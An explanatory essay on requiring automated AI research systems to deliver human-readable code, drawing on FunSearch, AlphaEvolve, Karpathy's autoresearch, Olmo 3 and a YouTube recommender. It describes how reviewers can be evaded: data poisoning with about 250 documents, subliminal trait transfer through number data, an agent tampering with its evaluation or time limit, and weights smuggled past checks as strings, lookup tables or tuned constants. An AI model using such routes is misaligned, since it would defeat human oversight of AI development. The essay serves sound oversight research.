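# Requiring automated AI research to deliver readable code instead of opaque learned components

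## What the rule asks for and why anyone would want it

A code-only rule requires an automated research system to deliver its results as human-readable programs, not as trained weights or other learned components. An automated research system is an AI system that helps build new AI systems by writing code, running experiments and proposing changes to how the next model learns. The rule is meant to let people keep inspecting this work as machines do more of it.

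Observers disagree about the worry behind the rule. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research to speed up AI progress and weaken people's ability to understand and control the results. Others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Some of the concern comes from inside AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

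### Weights, training and the recipe

Almost every leading AI system is a neural network, which turns an input (a picture, a sentence) into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine what it does, and a large network has billions of them. Nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training sets them: the network makes a prediction on an example, a formula (the loss) measures the error, and a procedure (the optimiser) shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. In its simplest form the optimiser applies one line of arithmetic to each weight $w$:

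$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Here $g$, the gradient, is the rate at which the error grows as $w$ grows, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After very many such steps, the network does its job well. What it has learned is stored in a file of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

The training recipe is the code, settings and data from which a model is trained. It is separate from the trained model, and people can often read it without much trouble. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model proposes a change to the recipe for an image classifier. The change is written as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. It replaces three blocks of network layers with six and swaps a standard optimiser for a variant with "weight decay", which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. A programmer who knows the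 field can follow the change in a minute or two, but they cannot work out from the diff which pictures the new classifier will get wrong, because that depends on the weights, which do not exist until someone runs the recipe.

### How a program search runs

Much of the interest in readable output comes from program search. In this method, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind established the method with two systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

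FunSearch is the simpler of the two. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be trivial (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Most of the program is usually a fixed skeleton, and the search rewrites only the one function that makes the important decisions. Each round goes as follows.

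1. The system draws two earlier programs from its store, favouring high scores and, among programs with the same scores, shorter texts. It puts them in order from worse to better and asks the language model to write the next version.
2. It runs the new program on a set of test inputs and combines the results into a score.
3. It throws away programs that break the time or memory limits or produce invalid output, and stores the others with their scores.
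4. It starts again, for something like a million proposals in total.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Every four hours it wipes out the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those from a good program in a surviving population.

The language model stays frozen during the search, which accumulates only the text of programs and their scores. The output of this kind of search is therefore necessarily code, and a code-only rule would create little extra work for its operators when they deliver the result.

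AlphaEvolve revises whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved one Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of proposals, compared with millions for FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues allow a single evaluation to run for hours on specialised chips, so an evaluation can consist of training a model and measuring how well it does. In that case, the search over programs is AI research. The main restriction is that grading must be automated, so AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments.

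*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement, reports that the system sped up the training of Gemini, the family of Google models it runs on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists similar open-source systems that outside groups have since built, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

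### How much AI research machines do now

By late 2026 program search is only one form of automated AI research, and general-purpose coding agents also do a great deal of everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

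The agents' success depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help. In October, they finished 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

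At Anthropic, another leading developer, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the production codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a second company figure in September. It is harder to establish whether this speeds up progress. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the question. It estimated that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most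 of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A code-only rule written today would apply to a large body of code, much of it not written by people. People still decide what research to pursue, and they could use what they learn from reading that code.

### Three strengths of the rule

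Anyone who drafts such a rule has to choose how much it covers. The mildest version requires only that every change a research system proposes to the training recipe be code that people can read. The resulting model can still be a neural network with billions of weights. The image-classifier diff described above would satisfy this version.

A stricter version adds that no learned component may stand in for a rule inside the recipe. (A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training and is stored in weights.) The optimiser shows why someone might want this. With weight decay, the simple update given earlier becomes

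$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(g + \lambda w)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly each weight shrinks. A reader can see what every symbol does. Now suppose that a research system delivers this instead:

$$w \leftarrow w - f_\varphi(g)$$

where $f$ is itself a small neural network and $\varphi$ stands for its own trained weights. The line of code that calls $f$ is perfectly readable, and a careless reviewer working under the mildest version might let it through. But the procedure that decides how the new model learns has become a black-box algorithm, one whose rule nobody can read off. The stricter version forbids it.

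The strictest version of the rule requires the finished AI to be plain code with no weights. That would rule out every current large language model as a product, and only a few people have proposed building AI entirely this way.

All three versions of the rule restrict only what the research system delivers, so the system itself can contain opaque components. FunSearch's output would comply even though its language model is an opaque network.

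The choice between versions also determines what people can learn. A readable recipe shows how someone made a model, including which data went in, what the loss rewarded, and what changed since last month. A reviewer could notice that a revision had dropped a safety-related penalty from the loss. The recipe will not show whether the trained model deceives its users. Under the two milder versions, people would still have to test the model or study its internals to find that out. Only the strictest version would let people read the AI's own decision procedure.

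### What code offers that weights do not

The case for the rule starts from ordinary engineering practice. Programmers can read code, compare versions, test parts separately and reuse useful parts elsewhere, but they can do very little of this with trained weights.

Perhaps the clearest advantage of readable code is that reviewers can see what changed between versions. In one AlphaEvolve run, 15 successive mutations improved a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. They added about 150 lines, and the diff shows where each one went. Some add random noise to help the program explore, and others penalise numbers that are far from a whole or half number. One addition, called "hallucination loss", replaces values at random, and a comment next to it explains why. A reviewer can question each of these changes separately. If AlphaEvolve had delivered a retrained network instead,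 the reviewer would have seen a huge number of small numerical differences, with no indication of which ones mattered.

Testing in parts was useful in hardware design. AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite of an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips in the standard language of chip designers, and the proposal had to pass checks that the modified circuit still computed correctly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that it is notoriously hard to verify that a neural network meets its specification.

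Google DeepMind makes the general case for readable code with a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company says the rule is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy because it is human-readable code. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't measure any of those four benefits, though the rule's more than a year in production is some evidence in its favour.

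### Readability, comprehension and explanation

The best-known statement in favour of program search as a source of understandable results comes from Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who claim that discovered programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". This is a modest claim, because a raw solution here is a bare list of numbers, and almost any short program would be easier to understand. In one case the list contains more than 200,000 vectors, which a program of a few lines can generate.

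The word "interpretable" also covers several different achievements. A small program, unconnected with FunSearch, shows the difference:

```
def g(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

Readability is how easily a person can follow the code, and this example is about as easy to follow as code gets. The sign `%` gives the remainder after division. As long as b is not zero, the code replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b. It then returns a.

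Comprehension is the ability to predict correctly what the program will do, and showing it takes a test. One test is to ask a reader what `g(18, 48)` returns. It returns 6, but someone who found every line easy may still expect an error if they assume that the larger number has to come first. The first pass swaps the two numbers to give (48, 18), and the following passes give (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0).

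A patient reader can answer every such question correctly by tracing the loop and still have no idea why the program works. An explanation gives the reason in a form that can be stated without the code and used to design something else. Here, the reason is that the numbers that divide both a and b are exactly the numbers that divide both b and the remainder, so each pass preserves the common divisors while a and b shrink, until only the greatest common divisor is left. A mathematician who knows this can build a similar procedure for polynomials without ever having seen the four lines above.

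FunSearch produced at least one result that offered a partial explanation. The goal was to raise a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line, grow with the number of dimensions. A program found by the search raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the resulting set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, a far smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The symmetry can be described without the code and it guided the new search, although it does not explain why symmetric sets should be large. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, said of the programs, "When I study them,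 I learn something" (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023).

This is real evidence, but it comes from favourable conditions. The programs were very short, the selection favoured short ones, and the readers were specialists who had helped to set up the search. The paper also describes a common strategy in FunSearch's programs for packing items into bins. Neither case included a test of whether readers could predict what a program would do, so the claim rests on readability and some explanation rather than on measured comprehension.

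### Will machine-written code stay readable?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also give a reason to expect readable code from language models in particular. These models are trained on code that people wrote, so they tend to produce code with similar traits. Older methods of evolving programs made random edits, with nothing to steer them toward code that looks human.

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, accepts this as a description of the present but expects it to stop being true. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (October 2026), Shavit compares programming with chess and Go. Game-playing programs at first imitated people. Once they trained by playing millions of games against themselves, they produced moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit argues that models trained to optimise code, rather than just imitate it, will likewise "shed our habits of clarity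 and structure". Programs will become what Shavit calls algorithmic objects. People will be able to test how they behave, but examining how they work will take a lot of effort and may yield little. Shavit does not regard this as a disaster, because AI tools will establish correctness and safety, and the AI that wrote a program can always return to analyse or modify it. Shavit therefore sees no need to spend effort on comments and readability for human maintainers.

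The essay is a prediction by analogy and reports no measurements. The FunSearch result does not refute it, because FunSearch used a frozen model and Shavit's argument is about training that rewards performance. The analogy does seem weak in one respect, since nobody penalised chess programs for playing moves that people could not explain, whereas the operators of a program search can reward clarity. FunSearch already favoured shorter programs, and AlphaEvolve lets users have a separate language model grade each candidate for simplicity and discard the ones that fail. Rewarding simplicity may reduce performance, and a language model's grades may not match a human reader's judgement. The option therefore does not settle whether the code will be readable, but it does mean that the outcome depends partly on what people choose to select for.

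Shavit's remedy is to trust AI tools to check AI-written code, which gives up what a code-only rule is meant to protect, a person's ability to check the work without relying on another machine. But the prediction is a serious problem for anyone who drafts the rule loosely, because a requirement only to "deliver source code" would accept every program Shavit has in mind, including those no human can follow.

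## Listing which parts of AI development can be written as reviewable code

A rule that requires only source code is too loose. Tightening it takes a list of what goes into a model and which of those things people can read. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to make such a list, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's family of language models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The institute released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models.

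### From web pages to trained weights

The first step is preparing the training text. Olmo 3's developers took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered them mostly with written rules. The rules drop pages from blocklisted addresses, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repetition. The filters left 38.8 billion documents, and removing exact copies, near copies and long passages that recur across pages reduced that to 9.7 billion. A programmer can read the code for these steps and dispute the thresholds.

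Other filters are learned components. A small trained classifier identified English pages, another sorted pages into 24 topics, and a third scored their quality after training on examples of good and bad text. For academic PDFs, the developers used two language models from Google's Gemma family to flag private information, then applied written rules to the models' output. The code that calls a quality classifier can be a single readable line, but what counts as quality depends on the classifier's weights. The stricter version of the rule bars learned components from the recipe, so Olmo 3's recipe would fail before training began.

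The developers also had to decide how much of each source to use. They trained many small models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures, fitted formulas that predict test performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. Anyone can read the resulting short list, which includes 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents, and 6.9% code from GitHub, but the reasons for those percentages lie in how the small models behaved.

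A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the short chunks that a language model takes in and produces. The program that builds a tokenizer usually works by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring chunks that occurs most often. It outputs a vocabulary of thousands of text fragments. People can look up any entry, but few would read the whole list.

The architecture, meaning the arrangement of arithmetic operations in the network, is ordinary code. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, for instance, a token can draw on only a window of 4,096 earlier tokens, while the last layer always has access to the full text. The loss function is shorter still. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

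$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. The optimiser is code too, unless it is itself a trained network.

Settings are the numbers that developers choose by hand or by search, such as the step size $\eta$. They are the easiest part of the recipe to read, but developers rarely record in the file why they chose them. Olmo 3's larger model used a peak step size of 0.0006, twice that of the smaller one. Ettinger and colleagues call this unintuitive and say that the larger model's bigger batches partly compensate. At a later training stage, they tried four candidate values in parallel. GPU kernels, small programs that specify how a graphics chip carries out an operation, are also code, although engineers cannot always explain why a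 fast one is fast.

After the model has learned to predict text, developers train it on tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task inside an environment, a grader scores the attempt, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is code when it runs a program the model wrote against a set of tests. Open-ended conversation has no such test, so developers often use a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, or ask another language model to grade the answer. In those cases the standard of good behaviour is stored in weights. This is a difficulty for a code-only rule because this stage of training directly shapes how the model behaves.

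An AI agent also needs a scaffold, which is code that feeds prompts to the model, runs its commands and saves the results. The prompts are text, usually short enough to read in full, but their effect depends on the model that receives them. Evaluations combine scoring code with sets of questions. Olmo 3's main development suite, for example, covers 43 tasks.

| Part | Class | What a reviewer can check | What the reviewer still has to find out |
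|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and rule-based filters | Code | Blocklists, thresholds, order of steps | What the surviving documents contain |
| Quality, topic and privacy classifiers | Learned | Where the code calls them, the cut-off score | Why a document gets its score |
| Training text | Text or data | Samples and source proportions | Almost all of the content |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | Text or data | Any single entry | How the splits affect the model |
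| Architecture | Code | Every operation | What each layer comes to do |
| Loss function | Code | The quantity that training reduces | What the model learns in reducing it |
| Optimiser | Code | The update rule | Where hundreds of thousands of updates lead |
| Settings | Code | Every value | Why the value works |
| GPU kernels | Code | The instructions, and their output against a slower version | Often, why the kernel is fast |
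| Environments and rule-based graders | Code | What earns a reward | Unforeseen ways of earning it |
| Reward models and model-based graders | Learned | Scores on chosen examples | The standard behind the scores |
| Agent scaffolds | Code | Tools, permissions and limits | What the model does with them |
| Prompts | Text or data | The wording | How the model responds |
| Evaluation scoring | Code | How answers become scores | Whether the scores predict real use |
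| Evaluation questions | Text or data | Samples, or all of a small set | What the questions fail to cover |
| Trained weights | Learned | Behaviour on tests | Behaviour everywhere else |

More than half of the rows are code, but that count is a misleading measure of coverage. The code rows mostly describe how training proceeds. The model's knowledge and preferences depend heavily on its data and on what graders reward, and a research system can change the data and the grading with almost no change to the code.

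### Autoresearch, one file that an agent may edit

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released a project in March 2026 that comes close to a best case for reviewers. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an AI agent a small, working setup for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer and contains the evaluation. The agent must not change it.
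- `train.py` contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. It is the only file that the agent edits.
- `program.md` holds the instructions to the agent, in plain English. The human edits this one.

*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, by Tan, quotes a post in which Karpathy puts the code at about 630 lines. The agent edits `train.py`, trains a model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent commits the change, which stores that version of the code with its own diff. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour. Karpathy says limiting the agent to one file keeps its diffs reviewable.

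The score is the number of bits per byte (bpb) on text that the model has not trained on:

$$\text{bpb} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p(t_i)}{B \ln 2}$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the test text, and $B$ is the length of that text in bytes. A lower value is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair if the vocabulary changes, as the walk-through *karpathy/autoresearch* explains.

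Tan reproduces the log of one run, in which the agent tried 83 experiments and kept 15. Here are three of the kept edits, written out with the setting names that Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, extracted from the file:

```
- TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE = 524288
+ TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE = 262144

- WARMDOWN_RATIO = 0.5
+ WARMDOWN_RATIO = 0.7

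- EMBEDDING_LR = 0.6
+ EMBEDDING_LR = 0.8
```

A minus sign marks a line that the agent removed and a plus sign marks its replacement. The top edit halves the amount of text that the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into five minutes. The middle edit makes the step size shrink over the last 70% of the run instead of the last 50%. The bottom edit increases the step size for the table that turns tokens into numbers. A reviewer can see that none of the edits changes the data, the evaluation or the time limit.

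This check matters because nothing in the software stops the agent from cheating. *karpathy/autoresearch* points out that the agent could remove the time limit, which `train.py` itself enforces, or tamper with the evaluation function. Either change would improve the score illegitimately but would be obvious in the diff, so code review works well against this kind of problem.

The log is much less useful for learning about the resulting model, which has about 50 million weights. In runs by Ferreira and colleagues, the starting settings score about 0.991 bits per byte. They report that Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. A drop of 0.013 bits means that the model gives each byte of the test text a probability about 0.9% higher on average, since $2^{0.013} \approx 1.009$. The improvement could come from better grammar, more memorised facts or better guesses at website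 boilerplate. A reviewer who has read every diff in the log cannot tell which of these it was, what biases the model learned, or whether it will repeat somebody's phone number.

Most of the agent's edits change settings, which limits what people can learn from them. Ferreira and colleagues compared agents with conventional tuning algorithms, giving each method 24 hours of training time. The best conventional algorithm, which could vary only 14 named settings, reached 0.9768 on average. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, and could rewrite the whole file reached 0.9770. At this scale, then, reviewers may mostly learn that some numbers worked better than others, but not why. The edits are still useful in practice. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that in a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, the agent found 20 improvements that together sped up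 the training of a larger model by 11%. Kahn also notes that the training code of leading models is orders of magnitude longer than 630 lines, so a reviewer at a large company would usually have a harder job.

### Why a readable recipe produces an unreadable model

The update rule $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$ fits on one line, but the gradient $g$ depends on the current value of every weight in the network and on the text in the current batch. Each update therefore depends on all the updates before it. Olmo 3's larger model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which comes to nearly 700,000 updates of 32 billion weights. Nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting what weights such a process will produce, so developers run it and test the result.

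The recipe also contains very little of what the model will learn. No line of `train.py` states that Paris is the capital of France, so a model that can name the capital learned it from the training text. Two models trained with the same recipe on different text can differ greatly. The loss function doesn't restrict how the model arrives at its predictions.

For the same reason, the size of a diff is a poor guide to its effects. Raising the `DEPTH` setting in `train.py` from 8 to 24 changes one number and triples the layers in the network. A change to a kernel can also have large effects, as in an experiment by Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. Their agents edited recipes for three training tasks, ran 1,197 trials without a person choosing or repairing any of them, and kept 45 changes. Each trial left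 a record of its hypothesis, code change, score and any failure.

In one of these tasks, an agent found that the code used a slow method to compute attention, the operation that lets tokens draw on earlier ones, and switched to a faster kernel. Later agents used the saved time to train on more text. Over 200 trials, the model's score on CORE, a set of language tests, rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. A reviewer can follow this history and attribute much of the gain to training on more text in the same time, which is more than most logs of settings allow. This explains why training became more effective, but it doesn't show which abilities improved or whether any of them are dangerous.

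In the experiment, agents also proposed changes to the architecture, not just to settings, in at least 157 trials (13.1%). Ning and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because agents assigned to other parts of the recipe sometimes rewrote program structure too. They add that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original transformer, the design behind current language models. Reviewers can recognise known techniques more easily, so these diffs may have been easier to read than a more inventive system's would be.

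### Why data escapes code review

A change to the training data often appears in the code as a tiny diff, such as a new file name, a different percentage or a higher cut-off score, but it may involve billions of documents. Olmo 3's main training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 150,000 years to read it all.

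Sampling helps with common problems, such as a broken filter that lets in many advertisements, but it does little against rare documents planted on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested how many malicious documents an attacker needs to compromise a model, using models with 600 million to 13 billion weights trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

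Suppose that the same number would suffice for Olmo 3's mix, which draws on 3.87 billion documents. This goes beyond the sizes in the experiment. If $k$ of $N$ documents are poisoned and a reviewer reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n \approx 1 - e^{-nk/N}$$

With $k = 250$, the reviewer would have to read about 10.7 million documents for an even chance of reading a poisoned one. At one document a minute, that is about 89 years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the document as malicious.

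### Subliminal learning

Recognition can fail even when a dataset is small enough to read in full. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that have no visible connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

1. They instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
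2. They throw away every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and collecting 100 answers to each.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, they found it for four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. The follow-up extended the list to include the wolf, which Qwen2.5-7B named in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. A reviewer who read all 10,000 lines of the training data would have seen only numbers.

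The follow-up also found that the effect is fragile. The students trained with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. With rank 8, the setting in the original study, the wolf appeared in 20.8% of answers. The figure peaked at 50.4% with rank 32 and fell to 10.3% with rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction, the effect disappeared. The effect also largely depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) in training and testing. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf in only 12.9% of answers when tested with an empty prompt. With a prompt that introduced the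 model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This makes it less worrying for the main stage of training, where developers usually update all the weights, but LoRA is common in commercial services for customising models. The conclusion is still uncertain because the most consistent results came from OpenAI's training service, where they could not test their explanation because OpenAI does not disclose the training method.

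The experiments matter for a code-only rule because a research system might deliver a dataset written by a model. If the rule bans trained weights but accepts such datasets, a trait stored in one model's weights might still reach another. A reviewer would not find the trait by reading the data, but might find it by reading the script that produced them, since in these experiments the script contains the instruction to love wolves in plain English. If the trait came from the teacher's own training, it would not appear in the script, and the reviewer would need a machine comparison like the one Schrodi and colleagues used in 2025. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi's group eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

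### Agents that edit YouTube's recommendation model

Autoresearch trains small experimental models, but agents also change the code of models that serve the public. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the neural network that ranks videos. One agent runs every five minutes to suggest changes, start training jobs and score the results on past data. Another reviews the candidates once a day and decides which to try on live traffic. A shared journal records every configuration and its results.

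The proposals are easy for a person to read. Each has a short explanation and a diff that changes about 10 lines of a roughly 1,000-line model definition. The engineers chose this format because the agents often left out essential parameters or introduced syntax errors when they wrote out the whole configuration. In this case, making changes readable had no drawbacks and made the agents more reliable.

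One successful change replaced part of the network with what the agent called a gated path. In mathematical notation, the new code computes

$$h = \mathrm{relu}(W_1 x), \qquad y = (W_2 h) \odot \sigma(W_3 h)$$

Here $x$ is the input, relu replaces negative numbers with zero, $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The right-hand factor contains 32 numbers, each of which controls how much of a signal gets through. A reader can see this from three lines of code, but which signals are suppressed, and for which viewers, depends on the trained matrices. $W_2$ and $W_3$ alone contain $2 \times 128 \times 32 = 8{,}192$ weights. On live traffic, the change raised YouTube's main company-wide metric by 0.06% and the metric for that part of the site by 0.14%. These gains are respectable for a mature system, since on average the agents' improvements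 beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the company-wide metric.

The agents also rewrote the reward, the formula that defines the ranking model's objective. The old reward had the form $(A + B) \times C$. The new one multiplies this by a factor that reflects whether the viewer is actively engaging with the site. This change is probably the best argument in the YouTube case for requiring code. A reviewer can see that the company has started to reward something new, which a trained reward model would have hidden, and can ask whether it serves viewers or merely keeps them on the site.

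Engineers may not read the formula, however. Wang and colleagues say that engineers are needed only to supply the initial research idea and to review the experiment metrics at the end. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 under the old workflow. All of the agents' changes to the model definition would satisfy the mildest version of a code-only rule, but an engineer could approve a launch from the metrics without opening the diff. To make a difference at YouTube, the rule would also have to require someone to read the code.

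## Defining what counts as code

Requiring someone to read the code achieves little if the file contains nothing a person can understand. A code-only rule therefore needs a definition of code based on more than file format.

A small game-playing network shows why. At the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that play a miniature version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Such a network takes in 600 numbers that describe a 10 × 10 board, passes them through two hidden layers of 32 units each, and gives a score to each of 6 possible moves. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one further number called a bias. With the biases, the network contains

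$$(600 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 6 + 6) = 20{,}486$$

numbers. Anyone can paste them into a Python file, which would look like this (with made-up values at the top):

```
W1 = np.array([[0.0817, -0.1132, 0.0649, ...   # 600 rows of 32
b1 = np.array([...                             # 32
W2 = np.array([[...                            # 32 rows of 32
b2 = np.array([...                             # 32
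W3 = np.array([[...                            # 32 rows of 6
b3 = np.array([...                             # 6

def act(x):
    h = np.maximum(0, x @ W1 + b1)
    k = np.maximum(0, h @ W2 + b2)
    return np.argmax(k @ W3 + b3)
```

With the lists filled in, this is valid source code, and a programmer can follow `act` in a few seconds. Reading the lists at one number per second would take more than five and a half hours, and the reader would still not know how the network plays. There is also no obvious part to skip. Goworek and colleagues report that a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses nearly all of its weights, which have a median size of 0.08.

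### Other ways to comply in form only

A research system could record what a trained network does and deliver that record as code. Goworek and colleagues tested one network's moves in 49,189 Breakout positions. A lookup table pairing each position with a move would be valid code and contain no weights. A reviewer could check any entry but would not find a strategy in the table, and it would contain no move for any other position.

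Tuned constants are harder to spot because they can be scattered through a program. A filter for web pages might consist of 400 `if` statements, each with a threshold and a penalty that an automatic search has adjusted. One line might subtract 0.218 from a page's score if more than 3.7% of its words are in capitals. Each line is easy to read, but nobody can explain why the threshold is 3.7% rather than 5%, and the verdict depends on the sum of hundreds of such penalties. The search has in effect trained the program, and the constants serve as its weights.

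When code calls another model, the learned component sits outside the file, as with the classifier that scored the quality of Olmo 3's web pages. People often have good reasons to write code this way. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes everyday jobs that are hard to reduce to clean rules, such as picking out the important lines in a log or ranking search results by what the user meant. It notes that programmers increasingly send these jobs to large language models over the internet, and proposes instead compiling a plain-language description of the job into a small neural file that runs on the user's own machine. That file is cheaper and easier to reproduce, but it is still a learned component.

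A file can also contain no weights but train a network every time it starts. The mildest version of the rule allows this as a training recipe, but under the stricter version it would be a way to get a learned optimiser into the recipe without delivering one.

### Tests a rule-writer could apply

Lehmann (2026) had to solve a version of this problem in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, an experiment in which language models deliver a Python function that must build a network's weights without training, fitting or searching for them. Automatic checks allow only 24 named libraries and reject code that opens files, loads saved arrays or runs text as code. They also flag, but do not reject, code that contains more than 1,000 numeric constants, uses routines that solve systems of equations, has open-ended loops or takes more than 30 seconds of computing.

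Of 3,719 networks, 210 were flagged. Of these, 193 had open-ended loops, which are an ordinary feature of programs, while only 14 had too many constants and 5 used an equation solver. Excluding all the flagged networks barely changed the results, but a company's reviewers would spend most of their time on loops.

The cap on constants would admit some opaque components and reject some readable code. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) worked with a tractor-steering network of 253 weights, trained with PPO over 20 million simulated steps. The network would pass a 1,000-constant cap, although Oksanen describes trained controllers as black boxes in which no one can explain why any single number has its value. The same cap would reject a tide table copied from an official almanac, even though anyone could check the table against the almanac line by line.

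Counting constants also misses numbers stored as text. The Breakout network's 20,486 numbers, at four bytes each, fit into one string of about 82,000 bytes, which `struct`, one of Lehmann's permitted libraries, can turn back into numbers. Lehmann designed the checks for a writer that might break the rules by accident. A research system that earns higher scores by getting learned components past a check is a harder case.

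A limit on compressed file size would rule out the string of trained weights, because the weights look nearly random and hardly compress. But the tractor network takes up about a kilobyte and would still pass, while a long, plainly written program might not.

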